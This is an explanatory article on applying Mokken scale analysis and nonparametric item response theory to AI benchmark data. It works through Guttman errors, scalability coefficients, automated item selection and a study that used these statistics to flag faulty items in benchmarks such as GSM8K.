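# Nonparametric tests of monotonicity and item ordering in AI benchmark data

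## What must be true for benchmark items to order language models on one scale?

Mokken scale analysis is a set of statistical methods for checking whether answers to a group of questions put respondents in order on a single attribute. Researchers have used it mainly on attitude questionnaires, health surveys and ability tests. It belongs to item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that relates each answer to an attribute nobody can observe directly. The same methods apply to an AI benchmark, which is also a group of questions (the items), with language models as the respondents.

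The data form a response matrix, a table with one row per language model and one column per item, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The language models form the model pool. A leaderboard typically reduces each row to the proportion of correct answers and ranks the language models by that number. Here is a small invented matrix for a mathematics benchmark.

| Language model | Two-digit sum | Fraction problem | Quadratic equation | Integral | Olympiad problem | Correct |
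|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

C, D and F all score three, so the ranking treats them as equal. C and D solved the three easiest items, while F solved the integral and the olympiad problem but failed on fractions. Most people would hesitate to call that the same level of mathematical ability. Whether equal ranks are justified depends on how the items relate to whatever the benchmark measures, and item response theory has precise terms for describing this relationship.

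### One trait, and curves that never fall

The latent trait, written θ, is the unobserved attribute that the items should measure, such as mathematical ability. Every language model has some position on it. The item response function of item j, written P_j(θ), gives the probability that a model at position θ answers the item correctly. If models always return the same answer to the same item, one can read this probability as the share of models at position θ that would pass the item.

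Ranking by proportion correct is safe if three assumptions hold. The first is unidimensionality, which means that a single trait is enough to explain the answers. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017), in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, describe two common ways for it to fail. The attribute may consist of several parts that need separate scales, as when a benchmark pools contract law with organic chemistry. Or an unintended attribute may affect the answers. Their example is language skill in personality questionnaires, and reading comprehension can affect answers to long mathematical word problems in much the same way.

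Local independence is the assumption that answers to different items are unrelated once the trait level is fixed. Formally, the probability of a whole row of answers is the product of the probabilities of the single answers:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_J = x_J | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(X_J = x_J | θ)

Local independence assumes that items correlate across a model pool only because strong language models tend to pass most of them and weak ones tend to fail most of them. Suppose two items ask about the same passage, and language models at some level of reading ability pass each with probability 0.6. Under local independence, 36% of these models pass both. If misreading the passage makes a model fail both items, the share that passes both will be closer to 60%, and the benchmark will count one success twice.

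Monotonicity is the assumption that no item response function falls as the trait rises, though it may stay flat or jump suddenly upwards. The obvious violation in a benchmark is an item with a wrong answer key. Its curve slopes downwards because language models that are better at the task more reliably give the answer that the key marks as wrong. Sijtsma and van der Ark expect a deep dip across the middle of the trait range to damage the ordering of respondents more than a shallow dip at the top end.

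The monotone homogeneity model makes only these three assumptions. According to *Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models* (Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, 2025), when items are scored right or wrong, the model permits ordering respondents on the trait, in a probabilistic sense, by their number of correct answers. When items allow partial credit, the total score only supports splitting respondents into a higher and a lower group.

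Unidimensionality, local independence and monotonicity can be tested only jointly. Junker and Sijtsma (2001) note in *Nonparametric Item Response Theory in Action* that no two of the three restrict the data at all. Without monotonicity, one can assign every possible row of answers its own point on a line. Each point then determines the answers completely, so a single trait and local independence hold trivially. Without unidimensionality, one can give every item its own trait. Without local independence, one can make every item's curve flat at its overall pass rate and leave all the correlations unexplained. Any response matrix fits each of these constructions. Together, however, the three assumptions have consequences that data can contradict, for instance that no two items correlate negatively in the population of respondents.

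### The Guttman scale and invariant item ordering

The strictest form of a common order is the Guttman scale, which is older than any of these probabilistic ideas. In a Guttman scale, whoever passes a harder item also passes every easier one. An item's difficulty here is just the share of respondents who fail it. A row that follows the rule is a Guttman pattern, and a Guttman error is a pair of items where the respondent passes the harder one and fails the easier one. Rows A to E above are Guttman patterns. F has four errors because it fails two items (fractions and the quadratic) that are both easier than two it passes.

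Five items allow 32 different patterns of answers, but the rule permits only six of them, the Guttman patterns, one for each possible score. A score of three is therefore enough to identify which three items a language model answered correctly. Each item response function is a step, equal to 0 for every language model below the item's position on the trait and 1 for every language model above it.

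Real answers are noisier than that, but a weaker version of the same idea can still hold. A set of items has an invariant item ordering if the items have the same order of difficulty, ties allowed, at every level of the trait. In symbols, if item i is harder than item j overall, then P_i(θ) ≤ P_j(θ) for every θ. The curves may touch or overlap but may not cross. Monotone homogeneity plus this fourth assumption gives the double monotonicity model.

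Monotonicity and invariant item ordering are easy to confuse because both concern order. Monotonicity means that, on any one item, a stronger language model has at least as good a chance of answering correctly as a weaker one. Invariant item ordering means that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model, so the integral should be at least as hard as the fraction problem for weak and strong models alike. A benchmark can have the first property without the second. For example, weak models might nearly always get a long multiplication wrong and strong ones nearly always get it right, while about half of the weak models and slightly more of the strong ones can answer a trivia question. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on both items, but the multiplication is the harder item for weak models and the easier one for strong models.

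Sijtsma and van der Ark explain that under monotone homogeneity, a higher score means more correct answers but does not show which ones. With the extra assumption of double monotonicity, one may also expect the higher scorer to have passed the items that the lower scorer passed, and some harder ones. They also warn that real data often lack an invariant item ordering, because a large number of rising curves has so many opportunities to cross.

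### How the measurement models nest

Most of the item response theory that readers will meet elsewhere is parametric, meaning that it fixes the shape of the curves by a formula with a few numbers to estimate. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P_j(θ) = e^{α(θ − δ_j)} / (1 + e^{α(θ − δ_j)})

Here δ_j is the difficulty of item j, and α is a slope that all the items share. The curves are S-shaped, and changing the difficulty only shifts them sideways. The two-parameter logistic model gives each item its own slope α_j, so some items can separate strong language models from weak ones more sharply than others do.

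van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, places these formulas on a line from the strictest to the most permissive. As the common slope α grows towards infinity, the Rasch curves steepen into steps, and the result is the Guttman scale. For a finite slope the steps soften, yet the curves still cannot cross. Subtracting the log-odds of a correct answer on item j from those on item i leaves α(δ_j − δ_i), in which θ does not appear. The easier item is therefore easier by the same margin for everybody. So the Rasch model satisfies double monotonicity, and van Schuur calls double monotonicity the ordinal version of the Rasch model.

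When items have unequal slopes, their order of difficulty can change with ability. For example, one item might have slope 0.5 and difficulty 0, and another slope 2 and difficulty 0.6. For a language model at ability θ = −1, the pass probabilities are about 0.38 and 0.04. At θ = 2 they are about 0.73 and 0.94. Both curves rise everywhere, so monotonicity holds, but they cross at θ = 0.8, where the order of difficulty reverses. Any two curves of the two-parameter model with different positive slopes cross exactly once. If the crossing lies far outside the range of ability in the model pool, the order will look invariant in the data. An item with a negative slope violates monotonicity.

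One way to compare all the measurement models is to fix a trait level, take the language models at that level that pass exactly one of two items, and ask which item they passed.

| Measurement model | Item response functions | Which of two items a language model passes, if it passes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Guttman scale | Steps from 0 to 1 | Always the easier |
| Rasch | S-shaped, same slope for all items | Odds favour the easier, by the same factor at every trait level |
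| Double monotonicity | Any shape that never falls; no crossings | Odds never favour the harder, but the factor can vary with the trait |
| Two-parameter logistic, positive slopes | S-shaped, own slope for each item | If the slopes differ, odds favour one item below the crossing point and the other above it |
| Monotone homogeneity | Any shape that never falls | Odds can switch sides any number of times |

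The Rasch model is a special case of both the double monotonicity model and the two-parameter model. Both of those are special cases of the monotone homogeneity model, but neither is a special case of the other. The three-parameter model is also a special case of monotone homogeneity. It suits multiple-choice benchmarks because it adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for guessing.

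Van Schuur's version of monotone homogeneity also requires that a respondent located exactly at an item's position pass it with probability 0.5. Koopman and colleagues, and Junker and Sijtsma, impose no such condition. The definition without this condition is more sensible here because it admits very hard benchmark items, whose curves may level off well below one half even for the best language models available.

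### Why "nonparametric", and in what sense weaker

Psychometricians call the two Mokken models nonparametric because neither uses a formula with parameters for the curves or for the distribution of the trait among respondents. Both models make assumptions only about order. Monotone homogeneity is weaker than the Rasch and two-parameter models in the exact sense that it can explain every response matrix they can, as well as some they cannot. Koopman and colleagues draw two practical conclusions from this. If the aim is only to order respondents, the weaker model is preferable, since it fits whenever the stronger ones do and often when they do not. If monotone homogeneity fails, all the popular one-trait parametric models fail too, even if their estimates look reasonable.

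Junker and Sijtsma compare a parametric model to a grid that the analyst stretches over the data and that bends in only a few ways. A logistic curve, for example, cannot show a bump or a dip. When an item's true curve rises and then falls, the fitted slope moves towards zero, and the item simply appears to discriminate poorly. A nonparametric curve shows the fall, which may prompt someone to check the answer key.

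*Nonparametric Item Response Theory for Multilevel Test Data* (Koopman, 2022) recommends the weaker Mokken models when items are new and little is known about how they relate to the trait, as is the case for most benchmarks at release. However, Mokken models do not yield an estimate of θ, so procedures that depend on one, such as adaptive tests that choose the next item according to the current ability estimate, still need a parametric model.

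Common alternatives to these models can give misleading results when items differ greatly in difficulty. Van Schuur constructed a data set of 100 imaginary citizens and six forms of political participation, three rare (2 to 10% take part) and three common (45 to 50%). The data contain no Guttman errors, so they are perfectly one-dimensional. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding dimensions, returned two components, one for the rare activities and one for the common ones. The method treats items as if they had the same distribution, so differences in popularity appeared as separate dimensions. It is prone to the same error on a benchmark that mixes trivial and nearly impossible items.

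### From Guttman to Mokken

Louis Guttman, an American-born sociologist, published his scale in 1944. He wanted a picture of the whole data set, which he called a scalogram, with "one row for each type of person" (quoted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*). The response matrix above, with its easy columns on the left, descends from the scalogram. Guttman's technique lacked a good criterion for how much deviation from the perfect pattern was too much, and according to van Schuur the standard statistical packages eventually dropped it. The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a better measure in 1947 and 1948. She assumed that in a test of one ability, whatever helps a person with one item may help with another or make no difference, but never hinders. From this she developed a coefficient of homogeneity, which compares the association between two items with the strongest association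 their difficulties allow.

Some of Guttman's successors, as van Schuur recounts, treated the deviations as systematic and looked for further dimensions to explain them. Others treated them as chance and made the scale probabilistic, as Rasch did in 1960 with his formula. Mokken (1971), in *A Theory and Procedure of Scale Analysis*, also made the scale probabilistic, but without Rasch's formula, and adopted Loevinger's coefficient as his main tool. He worked in political research, where he considered parametric methods "too pretentious and intricate for the level of information" in the data (quoted in Wind, 2017, *An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis*). Mokken and Lewis (1982), in *A nonparametric approach to the analysis of dichotomous item responses*, presented the theory as a natural generalization of Guttman scaling and of classical test theory, the older tradition built on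 total scores.

### An order without units, and three checks

The Mokken assumptions do not fix the distances between language models. If θ is replaced by any order-preserving transformation, such as e^θ, every rising curve still rises and no new crossings appear, so the assumptions hold on the new scale whenever they hold on the old one. A benchmark that satisfies them may show that language model A is ahead of B and B ahead of C, but not that A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C, even when the percentages differ by 20 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

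Nobody observes θ, so analysts must test the assumptions using proxies from the response matrix. Wind sorts the usual tests into three groups. Scalability tests use the coefficient H, the later form of Loevinger's coefficient, which compares the number of Guttman errors in the data with the number expected if the items were unrelated. Monotonicity tests check whether the proportion correct on each item rises, or at least does not fall, with the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on the other items. Item ordering tests check whether the same items are hardest for both low and high scorers.

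Researchers report scalability coefficients more often than they report checks of monotonicity or invariant item ordering. When Sijtsma and van der Ark surveyed recent applications in March 2016, 97% of the articles they kept reported scalability coefficients, 32% reported a check of monotonicity, and 22% reported a check of invariant item ordering.

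## How closely do the answers follow a Guttman pattern?

Every real response matrix contains some Guttman errors like those of language model F in the matrix above, if only because language models sometimes miss easy items or guess hard ones correctly. To judge whether a benchmark comes close to a Guttman pattern, an analyst must compare the number of errors with a standard. Guttman and Mokken chose different standards, and Guttman's proved far too easy to meet.

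An invented benchmark has three items, A, C and B, from easiest to hardest. Of 100 language models, 80 pass A, 60 pass C and 40 pass B. The eight possible rows of answers occur as follows.

| A | C | B | Language models | Guttman errors in the row | Fewest answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
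| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The Guttman patterns are at the top, and 82 of the 100 language models have one of them. The other 18 make 20 errors between them (12 + 4 + 2 × 2). If two items have equal totals, the analyst can treat either one as harder without changing the number of errors.

Koopman notes that analysts also count Guttman errors within a single row to find respondents with unusual answers. Language model F gave three right answers and two wrong ones, so it made four of a possible six Guttman errors.

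### Why researchers gave up Guttman's coefficient

Guttman wanted to know how well the total scores would reproduce the individual answers. His coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the proportion of answers that are errors. Researchers have counted these errors in several ways. One is to find the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make every row a Guttman pattern.

In the example, each of the 18 irregular rows needs one change. The 100 language models gave 300 answers, so the coefficient is 1 − 18/300 = 0.94. Researchers usually accepted a scale with a coefficient of 0.90 or above, and by that rule this benchmark passes.

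Suppose the three items were independent, but the same numbers of language models passed them. The share of rows with the pattern 1, 0, 1 would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. The other three irregular patterns would have shares of 0.072, 0.048 and 0.032. In total, 28 rows in 100 would be irregular, each one change away from a Guttman pattern. The coefficient would be 1 − 28/300, or about 0.91, so three independent items would also pass.

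The coefficient of reproducibility becomes uninformative with more extreme items. If every item in a benchmark had a pass rate of either 95% or 5%, changing only the minority answers, which are 5% of the total, would give all language models the same Guttman pattern. Reproducibility therefore could not fall below 0.95, regardless of which models gave those answers. The coefficient mostly reflects how far the pass rates are from one half. Loevinger's coefficient instead compares the number of errors with the number expected from the item totals alone.

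### The coefficient for a pair of items

For two items, let F be the number of Guttman errors in the data and E the number one would expect if the items were unrelated. The scalability coefficient of the pair is

H = 1 − F / E

For items A and B, the answers of the 100 language models are:

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| A right | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

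A is the easier item, so failing A but passing B counts as an error. Two language models do this. If the items were unrelated, 40% of the 20 models that fail A would pass B, which makes 20 × 40 / 100 = 8 expected errors. H is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, meaning there are 75% fewer errors than expected by chance. For a real pair of test items answered by 268 students, Wind counts 16 errors against 34.57 expected, which gives an H of 0.54.

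H is 1 when there are no errors, 0 when there are as many as chance would produce, and negative when there are more. Its lowest possible value depends on the item totals. At most 20 language models could fail A and pass B, so the lowest possible H for this pair is 1 − 20/8 = −1.5.

The same coefficient can also be written in terms of covariance, the usual measure of how far two variables rise and fall together. Straat (2012), in *Using Scalability Coefficients and Conditional Association to Assess Monotone Homogeneity*, defines H in this way. Write p_A and p_B for the proportions of language models that pass each item, p_AB for the proportion that pass both, and N for the number of language models. Then

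F / N = p_B − p_AB

E / N = (1 − p_A) × p_B = p_B − p_A p_B

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves p_AB − p_A p_B, which is the covariance of the two items. The covariance is largest when there are no errors at all, that is, when every language model that passes B also passes A. In that case p_AB equals p_B, and the covariance equals p_B − p_A p_B, which is E / N again. Therefore

H = (E − F) / E = Cov(A, B) / Cov_max(A, B)

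In the example, the covariance is 0.38 − 0.32 = 0.06, and the largest value possible given the totals is 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08. The ratio is 0.75, as before.

The ordinary correlation divides the same covariance by the product of the two items' standard deviations, here 0.40 and 0.49, which gives only 0.31. It could not have been higher than 0.41, because 80 language models pass A and only 40 pass B, so even in a perfect Guttman scale 40 models pass A and fail B. Items A and C also correlate at 0.31, but their ceiling is 0.61 and their H is 0.50. The two pairs therefore have the same correlation, although A and B come much closer to a Guttman pattern. This limit is also why principal component analysis, which works on correlations, split van Schuur's error-free data into a rare and a common dimension.

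### From pairs to items and the whole benchmark

For an item or a whole benchmark, one adds up the errors before taking the ratio.

| Pair | Errors observed | Errors expected | H | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| A, C | 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| C, B | 12 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The coefficient of an item, H_j, uses all the pairs that contain it:

- A: 1 − (2 + 6) / (8 + 12) = 0.60
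- C: 1 − (6 + 12) / (12 + 16) = 0.36
- B: 1 − (2 + 12) / (8 + 16) = 0.42

The coefficient of the whole set uses every pair once, so H = 1 − 20/36 = 0.44.

H_j can also be computed from covariances. An item's covariance with the rest score is the sum of its covariances with the other items, and H_j is this sum divided by the largest value it could take. For A, that is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. Under monotone homogeneity, the rest score orders language models on the latent trait, so Straat interprets H_j as an index of discrimination, meaning how sharply an item separates respondents low on the trait from those high on it.

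Overall H is an average of the pairwise values, weighted by each pair's expected errors. The pair C and B, the worst of the three, has 16 of the 36 expected errors and pulls the average down to 0.44, although the plain mean of the pairwise values is 0.50. Pairs that are far apart in difficulty get very little weight. If 95 of 100 language models pass one item and 5 pass another, only 0.25 errors are expected by chance, so a single observed error gives that pair an H of −3. On a benchmark with many nearly trivial and nearly impossible items, individual pairwise values can therefore be very low without indicating a problem. The weighting makes the item and overall coefficients less sensitive to such pairs. Overall H can never be lower than the lowest H_j.

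### Testing H against zero

Mokken's Z statistic tests whether a coefficient is larger than zero, the value for unrelated items. If two items are unrelated, their correlation in a random sample of N respondents varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1). For a pair, Z is therefore simply the correlation times √(N − 1). For A and B that is 0.306 × √99 = 3.05. It is the same for A and C, and 1.66 for C and B. For an item or a whole set,

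Z = √(N − 1) × (sum of the covariances) / √(sum of the products of the two item variances)

where both sums run over the pairs concerned. This gives 4.31 for A, 3.21 for both C and B, and 4.34 for all three items together. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so all these values are significant, though the pair C and B only just.

Z grows with the number of respondents, so a large Z does not mean that the answers are close to a Guttman pattern. With enough respondents, even a very weak association is significant. Whether H exceeds some useful value such as 0.3 is a more interesting question, but answering it requires a standard error rather than Z. The R package mokken computes standard errors for the scalability coefficients, as van der Ark reports in *New Developments in Mokken Scale Analysis in R*.

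In the example, the overall H is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.11 by the usual large-sample calculation and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.66. So one hundred language models are too few to judge with any confidence how closely the answers follow a Guttman pattern, even if we treat the models as independent draws from a population.

H cannot exceed 1, so its sampling distribution is skewed for very strong scales, and the ordinary symmetric interval may extend above 1. Koopman derived a transformation that keeps the interval within the possible range.

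### Mokken's thresholds are conventions

In *A Theory and Procedure of Scale Analysis*, Mokken proposed labels for values of the overall coefficient, H. A set of items with H below 0.3 is unscalable. A scale is weak from 0.3 to 0.4, medium from 0.4 to 0.5, and strong from 0.5 upwards. The three-item example has an H of 0.44, so it is a medium scale.

These numbers don't follow from any theorem. Monotone homogeneity implies only that the coefficients lie between 0 and 1, so a benchmark with an H of 0.1 may satisfy the measurement model. Straat explains that the reason for requiring higher values is practical, since items with low coefficients separate respondents poorly and a total score built from them orders respondents unreliably. A negative coefficient contradicts the model unless it is due to sampling error. But the model can fail even when an item's coefficient is high, because many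 violations of monotonicity are too local to make the item's overall association with the other items weak.

Wind adds that researchers have mostly applied the thresholds to psychological measures of feelings or development, and that the labels may not mean the same thing for achievement tests. A benchmark is much more like an achievement test than a mood questionnaire. In *On the Practical Consequences of Misfit in Mokken Scaling*, Crişan, Tendeiro and Meijer (2020) simulated tests with and without items that break the customary rules. They found that items with low scalability had some influence on reliability and on the ordering and selection of respondents, which is a much weaker effect than the word "unscalable" suggests.

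*The Mokken scale*, a critical discussion of the method, raises a more basic objection to reading H as a measure of item quality. It argues that H responds to properties of the item set that are unrelated to Mokken's requirements for the curves. One such property is the spread of difficulties, and a small calculation shows how much it can affect H.

Suppose that half of a pool of language models is weak and half is strong, and that the strong half has nine times the weak half's odds of success on every item. All items then discriminate equally well under the Rasch model. If weak models pass each of two items with probability 1/4 and strong models with probability 3/4, H for the pair is 0.25, which is too low for the items to form a scale. If one item is instead easier, with probabilities of 3/4 and 27/28, and the other harder, with 1/28 and 1/4, the odds still differ by a factor of nine on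 both items, but H is 0.56, which indicates a strong scale.

According to Straat, Mokken, Lewis and Sijtsma (1986) interpreted H_j as an index of discrimination in a group with a particular distribution of scores. This is a reasonable position, but it means that H is not a property of the items alone. Someone who finds an H of 0.35 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another should compare the spread of item difficulty on the two benchmarks and the spread of ability in the two model pools before concluding that the second benchmark has better items.

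### Selecting items automatically

Mokken also wanted to find scales within a larger pool of items. He defined a set of items as a Mokken scale if every pair correlates positively and every H_j is at least c, a lower bound that the researcher chooses (0.3 by default). Items A, C and B form a Mokken scale at that bound, since their coefficients are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.42.

The automated item selection procedure builds such scales from the bottom up:

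1. Compute H for all pairs. Start with the pair that has the highest value, provided that it is significantly above zero and exceeds c.
2. Among the remaining items, find those that correlate positively with every item chosen so far and whose H_j with respect to the chosen items is significantly positive and exceeds c.
3. Of these candidates, add the one that gives the enlarged set the highest overall H.
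4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no item qualifies. The chosen items are the first scale.
5. Start again with the leftover items to build a second scale, then a third, and stop when no acceptable pair remains. Items that fit nowhere count as unscalable.

With the bound c set to 0.3, the procedure starts with A and B, the pair with an H of 0.75. It then adds C, which correlates positively with both items and has a significant coefficient of 0.36, above the bound. With c = 0.4, C would be unscalable, leaving a two-item scale with an H of 0.75, which is more coherent than the three-item scale but makes a shorter test.

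The procedure never removes an item once it has selected it. An item that qualified early may fall below c as others are added and still remain in the set, which is then not a Mokken scale by Mokken's definition. Mokken advised removing such items afterwards. A good early choice may also prevent the procedure from finding a longer scale.

Straat gives an example with ten adjectives from a personality checklist, which 433 people rated as descriptions of themselves. The stepwise procedure began with "dependable" and "reliable" (H = 0.72), added "honest" because it fitted these two best, and ended with two scales of four items each. A different search found a single scale of seven items that did not include "honest".

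That search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It begins with many random divisions of the items into scales and removes items that violate the definition. Divisions with longer scales are more likely to survive into the next round, in which the algorithm swaps parts between them and reassigns some items at random. Straat scored each division so that one extra item in the longest scale outweighs any number of items in the shorter ones, because Mokken's stated aim was to make the first scale as long as possible. For the ten adjectives, the division with two scales of four items scores 4/10 + 4/100 = 0.44, and the division with one scale of seven items scores 7/10 = 0.70.

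The original stepwise procedure tests whether coefficients exceed zero but compares them with c as if they contained no sampling error. Another revision, by Koopman, uses significance tests for both parts of the definition.

### Does the procedure recover separate traits?

If a benchmark mixes two abilities, the procedure should ideally return two scales with the right items in each. Straat tested this with artificial data, where the true answer is known. Each data set had 1,000 respondents and 10, 20 or 40 items. The items either all depended on one trait or were split evenly between two traits, whose correlation was 0, 0.35 or 0.7. Straat also varied the spread of difficulties, the number of answer categories and the average slope of the curves, and generated 100 data sets for each of the 144 combinations. The lower bound was always 0.3.

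The slope mattered far more than the algorithm. The table gives the average number of misplaced items out of 40, meaning items that ended up in the wrong scale or in none. The items were scored right or wrong and had difficulties between −1.5 and 1.5.

| Average slope | One trait, stepwise | Two uncorrelated traits, stepwise | Two uncorrelated traits, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.80 | 31.85 | 30.39 |
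| 1.25 | 8.08 | 8.67 | 8.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With steep curves, both algorithms were almost perfect. With an average slope of 1, they misplaced three quarters of the items or more. They did about as badly when there was only one trait, so mixing up traits was not the cause. Most of the items had coefficients below the bound of 0.3, so the procedure rejected or scattered them. Lowering the bound would have kept more. A researcher who finds many unscalable items on a benchmark therefore cannot infer that they measure something else, because they may measure the same ability weakly.

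The genetic algorithm was clearly better at finding long scales when coefficients were close to the bound. In the hardest two-trait condition in the table (slope 1), it found the best of the competing divisions in 98 of 100 data sets, while the stepwise procedure found it in 3. The genetic algorithm took about 15 minutes for 40 items on 2012 computers. A third version, which allowed items to leave a scale, gave a different result from the stepwise procedure in 243 of 14,400 data sets.

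Straat concluded that the genetic algorithm was generally the best of the three methods, including at finding the true traits. But in later simulations with up to five traits, the stepwise procedure recovered the number of traits better than the genetic algorithm, and both did poorly when the traits correlated at 0.6.

Any method based on H has difficulty with correlated traits. Straat thinks a selected scale rarely measures more than one trait. Smits, Timmerman and Meijer (2012), in *Exploratory Mokken Scale Analysis as a Dimensionality Assessment Tool*, argue that scalability does not imply unidimensionality, and it is easy to construct a case that supports them.

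Suppose a benchmark has five algebra items and five programming items. Half of the language models are strong at algebra, half are strong at programming, and 80% are either strong at both or weak at both, so the two abilities correlate at 0.6. A model passes each item with probability 0.9 if it is strong at that kind of item and 0.1 if it is weak. Two items of the same kind then have an H of 0.64, and a mixed pair has an H of 0.38. H is 0.50 for each item and for the whole set. By Mokken's labels, the set is on the border between a medium and a strong scale, even though it measures two abilities.

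At a bound of 0.3, the selection procedure first selects the items of one kind and then adds the others, because 0.38 is above the bound. At 0.4, it stops after five items and puts the other five in a second scale. Straat's data contained little such merging, probably because the curves were not steep enough. Straat had left out steeper slopes after a pilot study in which they put all the items above the bound.

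For this reason Hemker, Sijtsma and Molenaar recommended running the procedure repeatedly, raising the bound each time, to see how the scales break up. Shenkin, Watson and colleagues did this in *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire* (2014), using 24 items answered by 802 people in their seventies. At bounds from 0.05 to 0.15, all the items formed one scale. There were two reliable scales at 0.20 and four scales at 0.25. At 0.30 there were five scales, two of them unreliable, and two items were in no scale. At 0.35 there were four scales, one with only two items, and five items were in no scale. The researchers chose the 0.30 solution and kept three scales with 18 of the 24 items, judging that a higher bound discarded more items without adding information. Earlier factor analysis had also found three groups of items, but one of the new scales drew its items from all three.

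## What have scalability coefficients shown about benchmark items?

Two recent studies computed Mokken's coefficients from language models' answers to find faulty items, such as those with a wrong answer key. Neither tested whether a whole benchmark forms a scale. The studies share two authors, and the second reuses answers and labels from the first, so their results are not independent.

### Three statistics on nine benchmarks

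Large benchmarks contain more items than anyone can easily check by hand. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, has 14,000 items in 57 subjects. Faulty items can change a ranking. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last to second place on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, after the items were revised. They looked for statistics that reviewers could use to decide which items to read first.

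The study used data from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public leaderboard run at Stanford, to build response matrices for nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Language models | Items | Who checked the flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | A psychologist specializing in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
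| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two |
| ThaiExam (school and investment exams) | 40 | 560 | A native speaker of Thai |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's creators |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 91 | 500 | The researchers, from public sources such as Wikipedia |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | The researchers, from public sources |

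They computed three statistics for each item and treated low values as a warning:

- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. This measure assumes that a normally distributed variable lies behind each 0/1 item and estimates the correlation between two such variables. For items A and B of the invented benchmark above, it is about 0.59, while the ordinary correlation is 0.31.
- Mokken's Z for the item.
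- The item-total correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the item and the total score.

On benchmarks of this length, Z and the item-total correlation are almost the same statistic. If r is the item's correlation with the rest score, s the standard deviation of the rest score, and V the sum of the variances of the other items, the formula for Z becomes

Z = √(N − 1) × r × s / √V

Leaving out one of several hundred items hardly changes s or V, so Z and r rank the items in nearly the same order. The item-total correlation differs from r only because the total includes the item itself, which also matters little with so many items.

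### What a negative value contradicts

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of reporting a language model's mean score. They assume that this score is a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that once we know how many items a language model passed, knowing which ones adds no information about its ability. Together with local independence, this assumption implies the Rasch model. They derive from the Rasch model that no two items correlate negatively and that every item correlates positively with the total score.

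The derivation needs much less than the Rasch model. It splits the covariance of two items into two parts:

Cov(X_i, X_j) = Cov(P_i(θ), P_j(θ)) + E[Cov(X_i, X_j | θ)]

Local independence makes the last term zero, leaving the covariance of two item response functions. If neither function falls as θ rises, their covariance cannot be negative. This holds for any benchmark that satisfies monotone homogeneity, because the argument does not depend on the logistic formula or the common slope.

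A negative association too large to be due to chance is therefore evidence against monotone homogeneity itself, whereas Truong and colleagues' argument suggests that it is evidence only against the Rasch model.

A positive association, however, does not support the Rasch model. Items with slopes of 0.5 and 2 in the two-parameter model also correlate positively, but the number of correct answers is then not a sufficient statistic for ability. A language model that passes only the steep item is probably stronger than one that passes only the flat item, although both answer one item correctly. A positive association also does not show that there is a single trait. Truong and colleagues find that associations stay positive with several abilities, as long as the abilities correlate positively and none of them makes success on an item less likely. The mean score may therefore be a poor summary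 even when a benchmark has no negative associations.

With so few language models, an item that correlates positively with the rest score can easily appear to correlate negatively by chance. If the true correlation is 0.1, the observed correlation would be negative in about one in six samples of 90 independent language models, and in about one in four samples of 40. Language models that share training data and architecture provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the real error rates are probably higher.

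### Were the flagged items faulty?

The first test used GSM8K, because Vendrow and colleagues had already marked 88 of its 997 items as ambiguous or wrongly keyed for a revised edition called GSM8K-Platinum. Truong and colleagues counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find by reading the items from most to least suspicious. All three statistics did much better than two simpler methods, based on the variance of the answers and on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. The reviewer would find many of the marked items early, but the rate would then drop quickly, and each statistic missed some.

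Truong and colleagues also combined the three statistics, using each to flag roughly the lowest 31% of items. Requiring all three flags gave a higher share of marked items at first, while requiring only one found more of them in the end. They conclude that the statistics flag different items. Z and the item-total correlation are so similar that most of the difference probably comes from the tetrachoric correlation.

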